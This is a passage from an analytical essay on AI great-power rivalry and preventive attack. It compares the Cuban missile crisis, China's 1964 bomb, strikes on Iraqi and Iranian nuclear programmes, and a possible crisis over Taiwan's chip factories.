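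Time pressure is missing too. Suppose that early in the rival's progress p is 0.3 and s is 0.9, that a year later both are 0.5, and that near the end p is 0.9 but s has fallen to 0.3. Attacking would avert an expected loss of 27, then 25, then 27, while C is 30 throughout. This leader never attacks, even when the danger is almost certain. But if p had been 0.35 at the start, an immediate attack would have averted an expected loss of 31.5, which is more than C. Waiting a year for better evidence would have lost that chance. So a small difference in how a leader reads the same ambiguous reports could determine whether the leader does nothing or attacks early over a danger that is probably not real. Arnold describes this choice between waiting for clearer information and striking on a fear in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

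The most important omission is probably bargaining. Kennedy made a demand and backed it with a threat, rather than attacking or doing nothing. A leader who gets a rival to stop this way avoids much of the loss without starting a war. Delaney thinks the United States might accept limits on its AI if China offered to slow down too.

A threat, however, has to leave the other side better off if it gives in. Rehman and his colleagues argue that MAIM may not do this, because halting a programme "would entail essentially the same costs" as having it sabotaged. If a developer is sure to lose the programme by complying and only might lose it by carrying on, it should carry on. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, includes a checklist for deterrence. Among other conditions, the threatened harm must outweigh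 what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Protecting itself would slow its research, and it might avoid the methods its rivals had threatened to punish, above all an intelligence recursion. If it hardened its data centres and refused to talk while others stepped up their sabotage, everyone would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. Slowing a rival and learning that it is hostile are real effects, but they fall well short of what Kennedy got from Khrushchev. Confirming its hostility may even start a worse crisis, in which both sides have fewer options than before.

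They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise, since vagueness can make a rival more careful. No country has tested how much damage to the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. Vagueness helps with deterrence, but it doesn't help the leader who made the threat decide whether the rival has gone too far.

### Preparing to live with a rival's progress

If a government cannot tell when to attack and could not achieve much by attacking, it may do better to prepare for the rival's advance. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and above all make its society and AI industry harder to damage. This approach, which Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, would include dispersed and hidden AI facilities, much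 stronger cybersecurity, and preparations to keep essential services running at a reduced level.

The proposal rests on the expectation that superintelligence will come in "a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly, with some abilities far ahead of others. Discoveries would need validation and new weapons would need factories, so no single moment would give one country control of everything. Mazarr thinks leaders on all sides will probably see this and calm down. This is a change of emphasis from 2025, when Mazarr and his co-authors expected the lack of a clear moment to make governments paranoid. Both views could be right, because uncertainty is frightening when a rival has announced that it may attack at some unknown point, and much less so when the rival has promised not to and would gain little by breaking its word. But Mazarr admits that the promise is weak, because the two countries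 trust each other too little for it to settle much. He also concedes that everything could change if a single, profound threshold did appear.

Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) depends less on gradual progress. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster first whatever course AI takes, and say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and new ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, drawing on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

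In the model, a resilient industry lowers s for a potential attacker. Countermeasures lower L, the loss a country would suffer from a rival's success, and so give that country less reason to attack. If L fell from 100 to 50 while C stayed at 30, a leader with an attack that averts 90 percent of the loss would need p to be above 0.67 instead of 0.33. With an attack that averts 40 percent, even p = 1 would not be enough. Mueller's earlier advice that the leading country should avoid overselling what AGI can do is meant to lower the rival's estimate of p, although companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to oversell it.

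Wildeford and Delaney sketch a harsher alternative, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and commit to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would make an attack look futile and ruinous, but it would also give China good reason to believe that the United States was seeking dominance.

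Resilience threatens nobody directly, and Mueller notes that most measures to protect AI facilities add little offensive power. But the defender pays most of the cost in advance, and a partial defence may be worth little, since an attacker can pick whatever remains exposed. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may not want to pay for duplicate facilities and accept slower work to guard against an attack they do not expect.

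## How clear the trigger and the remedy were in 1962

Kennedy's trigger and remedy in 1962 were less clear than critics of the comparison suggest. Historians who have studied American and Soviet records since the end of the Cold War describe a vague red line and a settlement that nobody could fully verify. If Kennedy took the risks he did without a clear trigger or remedy, a leader who feared a rival's AI might do the same.

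### The line at "offensive" weapons

Kennedy warned the Soviet Union twice in September 1962. In his *Statement on Cuba* of 4 September, reprinted by Teaching American History, he confirmed that Cuba had Soviet-made torpedo boats with short-range missiles, and that about 3,500 Soviet military technicians were there or on their way. He said he knew of no "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" on the island and no organised Soviet combat force. "Were it to be otherwise," he added, "the gravest issues would arise." On 13 September he told a press conference that the United States would tolerate defensive weapons in Cuba but not offensive ones (Coleman 2007, *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*).

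Officials had been considering "where and how we should draw the line", in the words of a memorandum that the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the first statement quotes. "Offensive" was a slippery answer. Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator and a persistent critic of Kennedy's Cuba policy, objected that whether a weapon is offensive depends on where its owner points it. Khrushchev said much the same at the height of the crisis, when he wrote to Kennedy that "the same forms of weapons can have different interpretations". Coleman thinks this was more than a debating trick, because Soviet planners classified weapons by their role and Western planners by their range and explosive power. (In private, though, Khrushchev had called the missiles offensive himself.)

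Kennedy's advisers had not settled exactly what would count as the trigger either. On 4 September they agreed that surface-to-surface missiles or nuclear warheads would be the tipping point, but did not say whether short-range missiles counted. Two days later Kennedy learned that analysts had spotted an unidentified missile site at the port of Banes. The analysts eventually decided that the missiles there were surface-to-surface weapons for coastal defence, with a range of about 50 kilometres, and the administration tolerated them. *Telegram 77871*, a cable to the head of the CIA, described a "middle ground" in which the character of the build-up was "a matter of interpretation".

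The warnings also came late. Soviet leaders had approved the deployment on 10 June, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington. On 7 September, three days after the first warning, Khrushchev added nuclear warheads for 12 Luna battlefield rockets and six nuclear bombs for light bombers, though he turned down a proposal to send 18 longer-range nuclear missiles.

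The red line committed Kennedy even though it hadn't stopped Khrushchev. On 16 October Kennedy asked his advisers what difference the missiles made, since the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, take the remark as evidence that America's much larger arsenal gave him no confidence. The remark also casts doubt on the usual reading of the crisis, that he risked war to stop a shift in the balance of power. He may have acted at least as much because he had said in public that he would not accept such missiles. If so, a leader who announced a red line on AI could risk war over a system that gave the rival no decisive lead.

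### How Washington nearly missed the missiles

Hardly anyone in Washington expected the Soviets to cross the line. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies approved the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate in which analysts concluded that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base more likely. Recognisable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area of western Cuba a day or two earlier.

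The analysts relied partly on the red line itself. According to Coffey's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, a review in the CIA's journal, they believed the build-up would stay defensive as long as Moscow understood how strongly Washington objected to anything else. Red lines in general carry this risk, because a government that trusts its warning has less reason to check whether the rival is obeying it.

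John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his analysts. From 10 August he told colleagues that Khrushchev might put offensive missiles in Cuba, since the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and would want to catch up. When a U-2 photographed anti-aircraft missile sites on 29 August, McCone reportedly said that the Soviets had not sent them "to protect the cane cutters" but to blind American reconnaissance. He was right about the offensive missiles but partly wrong about the purpose of the anti-aircraft sites. The Soviets planned to use the sites to guard the missiles against air attack, and Khrushchev wrongly believed that camouflage would hide the missiles.

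McCone was also easy to ignore. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, he had suggested staging a provocation at the Guantánamo naval base as a pretext for overthrowing Castro, and he spent much of September on honeymoon in France. The head of the estimates board asked the drafters whether any of them shared McCone's view. None did, and they left it out of the estimate.

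Meanwhile the administration had stopped photographing the part of Cuba that mattered most. On 10 September Bundy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had the U-2 flights cut back for fear of losing a plane. One U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and another had gone down over China on 9 September. Instead of one long flight over the island, they accepted four short ones, two of which stayed over international waters. Cloud then delayed the flights, because the CIA called off any flight if forecasters expected cloud to cover more than a quarter of the sky. McCone's deputy protested that without proper intelligence collection "the president would never know when the point of decision was reached".

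*The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes how the gap in aerial photography of Cuba ended. In a message dated 7 September, an agent in Cuba reported secret work near San Cristóbal. CIA officers feared that the White House would distrust a flight request from them, so they asked the Pentagon's intelligence agency to make it. McCone, back in Washington, brought a map of the unphotographed areas to a meeting on 4 October. On 9 October Kennedy approved a single flight over western Cuba, although an air force colonel put the odds of losing a U-2 over the island at one in six. The plane flew on 14 October, 45 days after the area had last been photographed.

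In their later book *Blind over Cuba*, Holland and David Barrett treat the gap as a very serious near failure. Holland argues that if the discovery had come a week or ten days later, analysts would have had to tell Kennedy that some of the missiles were ready to fire. He would then have faced a harder decision with less time to make it. The trigger was clear when it came on 16 October, but it came then because a few officials had pushed for a flight that others thought too risky. A government might hesitate in the same way if it had to provoke its rival to get a good look at the rival's AI.

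### What the photographs missed

American planes flew over Cuba freely after 16 October, but the flights gave an incomplete picture. The table compares what American officials believed with figures from Coleman and the National Security Archive.

| | What American officials had | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops | An announced peak of about 17,000, later raised to 22,000 | Almost 43,000 |
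| Medium-range missiles | 33 photographed | 42 |
| Warheads for those missiles | Presumed present, never found | 36 |
| Nuclear cruise missiles | Mistaken for conventional coastal defences | 80 warheads |
| Other tactical nuclear weapons | Luna launchers photographed, no warheads found | 12 Luna warheads and 6 bombs |

Another 24 warheads, for longer-range missiles that never arrived, sat in port aboard a Soviet ship. Decades later, the historian Michael Dobbs went through the American aerial photographs and found that analysts had never located the bunkers where the Soviets stored their warheads.

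Historians disagree about how far this ignorance misled Kennedy. The National Security Archive's editors think American planners discounted the possibility of tactical warheads in Cuba, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, later said he had been astonished to learn of them. But Coleman finds in White House recordings and other documents that officials presumed the Lunas had nuclear warheads, because intelligence agencies kept telling them this was the only prudent assumption. That presumption might have made Kennedy cautious, but officials still did not know how many warheads there were or what the Soviets planned to do with them. Some of the unrecognised cruise missiles were probably aimed at Guantánamo.

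An invasion could therefore have gone much worse than the Pentagon's figures implied. Documents from the National Security Archive (2012) include an estimate of 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days, assuming no nuclear explosions. On 2 November General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" provided nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders on the island were physically able to fire theirs, although on 27 October Moscow had forbidden them to do so without an order.

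The danger at sea was just as hard to see. On 27 October, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. It was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By Preble and Ruiz's account, the captain thought war had begun and ordered the torpedo's launch, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to consent.

Kennedy could be almost certain that the missiles were real, but he had a poor idea of C, the cost of attacking in the earlier model. A leader considering a strike on a rival's AI programme might be unsure both of C and of whether the threat was real.

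### The withdrawal

In his letter to Kennedy of 28 October, Khrushchev promised to remove "the arms which you described as offensive". Castro kept inspectors out, so the Americans had to check the removal by watching the departing ships. By 10 November they had counted 33 missile transporters on eight vessels, which matched the 33 missiles they had photographed in Cuba. But the Soviets said there had been 42. Kennedy's administration decided to believe both that there had been 42 and that all of them had been removed.

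The United States placed a good deal of trust in a government that had just lied about the whole operation. On 11 September the Soviets had described the arms going to Cuba as "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". Cuban émigrés claimed that there had been at least 80 long-range missiles and that some were still hidden in caves. Rusk wondered aloud whether the withdrawal might be "a gigantic hoax". Nobody could prove that the caves were empty, and the argument continued until February 1963, when McNamara showed dozens of surveillance photographs on television to document what had left and what was still there.

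Khrushchev misled Kennedy about the warheads. On 20 November, the day the quarantine ended, he assured Kennedy that all the nuclear weapons had left Cuba, but 98 tactical warheads were still there. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, had told Castro a week earlier that "even with ground inspections, it is practically impossible to find the warheads".

The Soviet tactical nuclear weapons left Cuba on 1 December aboard a cargo ship whose load American intelligence did not recognise. Soviet leaders had at first meant to leave the weapons there and eventually train Cubans to use them. They changed their minds because Castro, who had ordered his gunners to fire on American planes, seemed too erratic to trust with them. To make the decision easier for Castro to accept, Mikoyan told him that an unpublished Soviet law, which Mikoyan had most likely made up, forbade the transfer. American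 demands therefore had little to do with the withdrawal, since the Americans did not know these weapons were there and had never asked for them by name.

The two governments also had to work out which weapons the agreement covered. The hardest case was the Il-28, a light bomber that could carry conventional or nuclear bombs. Kennedy's quarantine proclamation had listed bombers, and his officials assumed that Khrushchev's promise included them, but Soviet crews in Cuba kept uncrating and assembling the planes. Kennedy did not want the settlement to get "hung up" on them, but McNamara persuaded him to insist on their removal, partly because he thought the American public would not accept leaving them there. Khrushchev held out until 20 November. Meanwhile, the American military kept preparing to invade, and its readiness peaked on the 15th.

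Kennedy's advisers were less worried about the Lunas, which Americans called FROGs. On 7 November an official pointed out that these were surface-to-surface missiles and so belonged on the original list. McNamara answered that "we didn't mean the FROGs". The Lunas stayed, along with about 500 anti-aircraft missiles, 150 coastal missiles and thousands of troops. Kennedy said later that month that he would rather have all this in Cuba than give the formal no-invasion guarantee Khrushchev would want in return for removing it. In Coleman's account, Kennedy knowingly accepted some permanent military risk.

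Officials worked out much of the definition of "offensive" after the crisis, when they considered which weapons they could tolerate. Kennedy got a partial remedy that he could only partly verify, and he judged it good enough.

### The missiles in Turkey

To get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, Kennedy also agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were obsolete, and his administration had already considered removing them. When the Soviets proposed the swap, Kennedy told his advisers that to any rational man "it will look like a very fair trade". He agreed to it despite Bundy's warning that allies would stop believing in American protection if Washington seemed to trade away Turkey's defence for its own safety.

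Kennedy kept the trade secret even from his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, who conducted foreign policy after Kennedy's death believing that Khrushchev had simply given way. The trade remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades. Bundy later admitted that the secrecy had misled the country and its allies into thinking "that it had been enough to stand firm". Preble and Ruiz argue that this legend distorted American strategy for decades.

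Remembering 1962 as a victory for firmness may also distort the comparison with AI, because it suggests that a government can threaten its way to safety if it will accept enough risk. Kennedy did accept a large risk, but he used the time he gained to find terms that Khrushchev could take. He was lucky that he could offer to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which mattered to the Soviets but were obsolete and easy for the United States to give up. It is harder to think of an equivalent for AI. The leading country could offer to slow its own programme, but that programme would not be obsolete.

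### A deployment reversed, a capability kept

The agreement covered only weapons in Cuba, and the Soviet Union went on building missiles at home. In October 1963, American analysts wrote in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* that Soviet leaders regarded long-range forces as a major element of their strategic position. A year later, in the CIA's *NIE 11-8-64*, they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missile launchers and a sizable fleet of missile submarines by the end of the decade. Two new types of intercontinental missile were already in flight tests. The analysts foresaw a "considerable strengthening of the Soviet deterrent".

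Kennedy had reversed the deployment of missiles to Cuba, but not the Soviet Union's ability to build and use such weapons. If McCone was right that Khrushchev wanted to make up for a shortage of long-range missiles, the withdrawal denied him a quick way to do so but did not stop him from building more of them. Within a few years the Soviet Union could threaten American cities from its own soil on a much larger scale than the missiles in Cuba would have allowed, and the United States tolerated that threat.

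Khrushchev could agree to remove the missiles from Cuba probably in part because he gave up only a forward position and some prestige. He kept the missiles and the factories and engineers that had produced them. If Kennedy had demanded an end to the Soviet missile programme, Khrushchev would have had to accept lasting inferiority, and it is hard to imagine a settlement within two weeks. A demand that a rival stop developing advanced AI is closer to a demand to end the missile programme than to the one Kennedy made.

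### Which contrasts with AI survive

The missile deployment was only partly visible in 1962, which narrows the contrast with AI. Aerial photographs showed the large launchers and transporters, but analysts had to infer the presence of the much smaller warheads. Somewhat similarly, a data centre is much easier to see than the work inside it. Kennedy's advisers assumed the worst about what they could not see, and a leader worried about AI might do the same. But the assumption was much safer in 1962, because nobody would ship medium-range missiles across an ocean without intending them to carry nuclear warheads, whereas a large data centre has many ordinary uses.

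The Soviet build-up came in stages, and Kennedy tolerated several of them, so the contrast between a sudden threat in 1962 and a gradual one in AI is narrower than it first appears. His line against offensive weapons was vague, but it still worked as a trigger because nobody in Washington doubted that a missile able to reach the capital was offensive, however much they argued about bombers and Luna rockets. A red line on AI could perhaps survive similar arguments about borderline cases, but only if there were some development that everyone recognised as a breach.

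Kennedy's example suggests that leaders will accept a remedy without being certain that it has been carried out. He could take the removal of nine missiles on trust because returning them secretly would have meant shipping large objects to an island that his planes were watching. A government that had agreed to delete an AI model could keep a copy without moving anything a plane could photograph. Even if the withdrawal was imperfect, both sides understood that it meant returning the missiles to the Soviet Union. A rival's AI programme is normally in its own country already, so withdrawal has no clear equivalent.

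## Nuclear programmes and Taiwan as closer precedents

Nuclear weapons programmes resemble AI development more closely than the missiles in Cuba do. A country builds such a programme over years, on its own soil, and often alongside civilian work that uses the same equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja chose Iran's programme for their own comparison. Many of the attacked programmes in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under international inspection, which makes them more like a data centre than a missile site.

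States have often considered attacking nuclear programmes but have rarely done so. According to a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, there had arguably been only three narrowly targeted attacks by then: Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, and Israeli air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria.

### China's bomb, 1963–64

China's nuclear programme is the closest thing to a second test of the Cuban decision, because Kennedy and most of the same advisers considered what to do about it within three months of the missile crisis. On 10 January 1963 Bundy told McCone that Cuba and the Chinese programme were the two issues most on the president's mind. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave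 up the effort. Mao Zedong had ordered the programme in 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, and later American nuclear deployments on Taiwan reinforced his decision.

American spy planes and satellites repeatedly photographed China's nuclear programme, but analysts misread the images. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had, and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from complete when it was months away from producing enough material for a weapon. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in the western desert. The analysts still expected no test before the end of the year, because they believed China did not yet have enough plutonium. On 15 October CIA scientists conceded that a test could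 come at any time, and guessed that it would come within six to eight months. China tested a bomb the next day, and the fallout showed that it used uranium.

Kennedy's officials had considered almost every way of stopping China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who had pressed for bombing Cuba, called open force "unrealistic", partly because China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it. In July Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev about working together against the programme, without success. Khrushchev thought China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them shouted loudest. In September the son of Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek proposed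 a commando raid, but Kennedy wondered whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for air strikes, but it required so many flights that they apparently thought nuclear weapons might be worth considering instead.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first to work out in detail what a Chinese bomb would change and what an attack would achieve. In 1963 he concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of power, because American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the known sites would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He warned that the Americans might not have found every site, that China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and that it might retaliate against Taiwan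 or American bases. In the terms of the earlier model, Johnson thought that L was smaller than Kennedy feared, s was modest and C was large.

He also looked for a trigger that other countries would accept. They might tolerate a strike if China broke a worldwide arms control treaty or attacked a neighbour. But China would probably test a bomb before any such treaty existed, and it might never attack a neighbour. The only unmistakable event to be expected was the test itself, which would come too late to prevent the bomb.

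On 15 September 1964 McCone, McNamara, Rusk and Bundy, all veterans of the missile crisis, advised President Lyndon Johnson to let China's nuclear test happen rather than attack without provocation. Johnson agreed the same day. An election was seven weeks away, and he was running as the candidate of peace. Bundy approached the Soviets once more about China's programme, but their ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted.

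This is the best historical evidence that fear of a rival's progress need not lead to a crisis like Cuba, though it is hardly conclusive. Kennedy died before anyone had to decide whether to attack, and Burr and Richelson think nobody will ever know what he would have done. A Chinese bomb also threatened much less than a decisive strategic advantage would. Robert Johnson could be calm because American nuclear superiority was so great, but a government that expected a rival's AI to cancel out its deterrent would not have that reason to be calm.

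### Iraq, 1981 and 2003

Israel had fewer doubts about Iraq. In the late 1970s France was building a research reactor called Osirak near Baghdad, and Israeli leaders believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* recounts how Israel failed to persuade France and the United States to halt the project. In 1979 Israel bombed the reactor core in the French port where it was awaiting shipment, but only damaged it. Iranian jets raided the site in September 1980 and hit secondary buildings. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

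Nobody had caught Iraq making a weapon when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The trigger was more like a deadline, since fuel had begun to arrive and bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material. The evidence that the reactor was dangerous was also thin. International inspectors monitored it, and France had promised to shut it down if Iraq misused it. American documents strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained the risk, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

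Israel claimed that its raid on the Osirak reactor had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and many Western officials came to agree. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the results were more mixed. Iraq had wanted the reactor mainly to learn skills it would need if it later acquired one better suited to making plutonium. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme where none had existed. He committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money as before, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Without the reactor, the scientists had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder, and they did it inefficiently. Iraq was still on the verge of being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991.

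Defenders of the raid can fairly point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. But the raid led Iraq to replace a reactor that inspectors and French engineers could watch with a programme that hardly anyone outside the country could see. United Nations inspectors could find and dismantle that programme only after Iraq was defeated in a war over Kuwait. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for attacks that succeed militarily but leave the attacker less safe in the long run.

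Braut-Hegghammer, who also wrote the Belfer Center brief, expects the effect of attacking a nuclear programme to depend on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a stronger reason to finish. In AI, both China and the United States would count as advanced.

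The memory of Iraq's hidden programme probably contributed to a false alarm. In 2002 American and British leaders said Saddam was reviving his nuclear effort. American officials cited, among other things, aluminium tubes that some analysts thought were parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors returned that November and found no sign of a revival, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had most likely bought the tubes for ordinary rockets.

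This counts against the view that a poor trigger will restrain leaders. The invaders went to war on bad evidence, partly because they expected to win quickly and easily. A leader who thinks C is low can act even when p is low.

### Iran, 2012–26

Outsiders could measure Iran's progress towards a bomb by its stock of enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable quantity. A bomb normally needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent of the isotope U-235, and roughly nine-tenths of the work is done by the time it reaches 20 percent. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20 percent uranium to begin the final stage for a bomb. Iran stayed below that amount, partly by converting some of its stock into reactor fuel, and in 2015 it accepted much tighter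 limits in an agreement with the United States and five other powers.

For a while, a precise red line seemed to work. But Trump left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Israel limited itself to sabotage for another four years. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, though American intelligence agencies had said that spring that it was not building a weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States joined in. Iran had passed the stage in Netanyahu's drawing years earlier, so although everyone could see where Iran stood relative to the line, the line did not determine when the attack came.

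The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but it also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. On 12 June Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites.

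About eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Trump's main reason was to prevent an Iranian bomb, according to Jakes (2026) in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*. Five months into that war, officials and experts thought it might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Iran appeared to have kept enough uranium for as many as ten bombs. However, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the stockpile figure of 440.9 kilograms dates from the day the bombing began in 2025, and that the IAEA cannot establish how much uranium there is now, in what form or where.

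More recent assessments are similar. The Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the strikes had caused a significant delay but that Iran still had the resources to rebuild. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb another site, Pickaxe Mountain.

Meanwhile, the remedy is again negotiation. Murphy (2026) reports in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that the American vice-president, JD Vance, said in October that Iran must make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end the war. By mid-November Iran was making the inspectors' return depend on a wider deal, according to *غروسي* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report in Asharq Al-Awsat. Enrichment limits and access for inspectors were the core of the agreement that Trump left in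 2018.

Hendrycks and Khoja made their comparison with Iran in September 2025, between the two campaigns. They hope only that sabotage would delay dangerous AI projects for some years, until states can verify each other's activities. Bombing Iran did delay its nuclear programme somewhat, but Iran responded by shutting out the inspectors that a lasting settlement would need.

### Where the nuclear cases mislead

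Leaders in these cases had two advantages they would lack against a rival's AI: inspectors can weigh uranium, and physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. At about 45 kilograms per bomb, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent is enough for nine or ten bombs. Nobody knows how many chips or what test scores would give a rival a decisive advantage, so leaders could not estimate in the same way how close it is.

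Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and neither did China before October 1964. Iran still did serious harm in the war. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines. By June the American government was tacitly admitting that it could not reopen the strait by force without unacceptable losses. A nuclear-armed rival could do far more damage.

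The Soviet Union's threat against China's nuclear facilities in August 1969 comes closer to the AI case. The two countries were fighting along their border, and China already had nuclear bombs. The Soviet Union never attacked the facilities, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether it ever meant to.

The nuclear cases therefore probably make preventive attack look easier than it would be against a great power's AI. Leaders may also become more frightened than they were in those cases. Israel, which believed its survival was at stake, bombed Osirak on thin evidence, while the United States, which had much less to fear, did not attack China's nuclear programme. This supports Rendall and his co-authors, because a decisive strategic advantage would put any rival in something like Israel's position, although Israel could attack without risking nuclear war.

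### A crisis over Taiwan

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the next crisis like Cuba's will be over Taiwan. TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. American AI companies depend on these chips, and China cannot yet make them at scale. Ferguson expects a "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" much sooner than most experts do, and thinks it could be the most dangerous moment of a new cold war.

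Ferguson's reasoning is close to Fearon's. The United States will probably reach superintelligence first, so China is the side with reason to fear waiting. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Ferguson argues that the United States would have such a weapon for at least six months while China did not. Xi Jinping might reasonably fear an American cyberattack and decide to move first, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and, with it, TSMC.

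China might not need to invade or even declare a blockade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. Taiwan and the United States have suggested in the past that Taiwan's chip factories would not survive a Chinese takeover. Ferguson finds this hard to believe now that American AI relies on them so heavily.

As a flashpoint, Taiwan resembles Cuba much more than a data centre in China or Virginia does. It is an island about 100 miles from one great power and under the protection of another. Its chip factories are large and cannot move, and satellites can watch every ship in the strait. Like Kennedy's quarantine, Chinese customs patrols would leave the other side to decide whether to fire first. If the two governments reached a settlement, the ships could go home. The trigger might be less clear, since a demand for customs duties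 is a smaller and vaguer provocation than a missile site. But both governments would at least know that something had happened and roughly what it was.

Even if China gained control of TSMC without damaging it, American companies would keep the chips they had already installed and the models they had already trained, including Mythos. If Xi acted out of fear of a cyberattack using an existing model, seizing the factories would leave that model in American hands and give the Americans a reason to use it. China might do better to wait. Ferguson himself cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, although by then the Americans would presumably have something better.

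China also might not be able to keep the factories running, because they need specialised machines and servicing from abroad, notably from the Dutch company ASML. Ferguson doubts that ASML would enforce American sanctions while relations between Europe and the United States are so poor, and he may be right. But if production stopped, both countries would have to rely largely on the chips they already had and whatever they could make elsewhere. American companies have far more chips, so a seizure that halted production could preserve the American lead for some time.

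A war over Taiwan would not necessarily be a war over AI, either. China claimed the island long before anyone made advanced chips there, and the United States has reasons to defend it that are unrelated to computing. If the two countries came close to war, historians might disagree for decades about how much AI contributed.

Control of TSMC would matter most in a long race, because AI companies constantly need more and newer chips. China could gain a great deal by cutting off the American supply if superintelligence is ten years away, but less if it is six months away, because the Americans may already have the chips they need. Taking Taiwan would therefore gain China the least when superintelligence is close, which is when its leader would have the most urgent reason to risk war.

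## What a rival can see of AI progress

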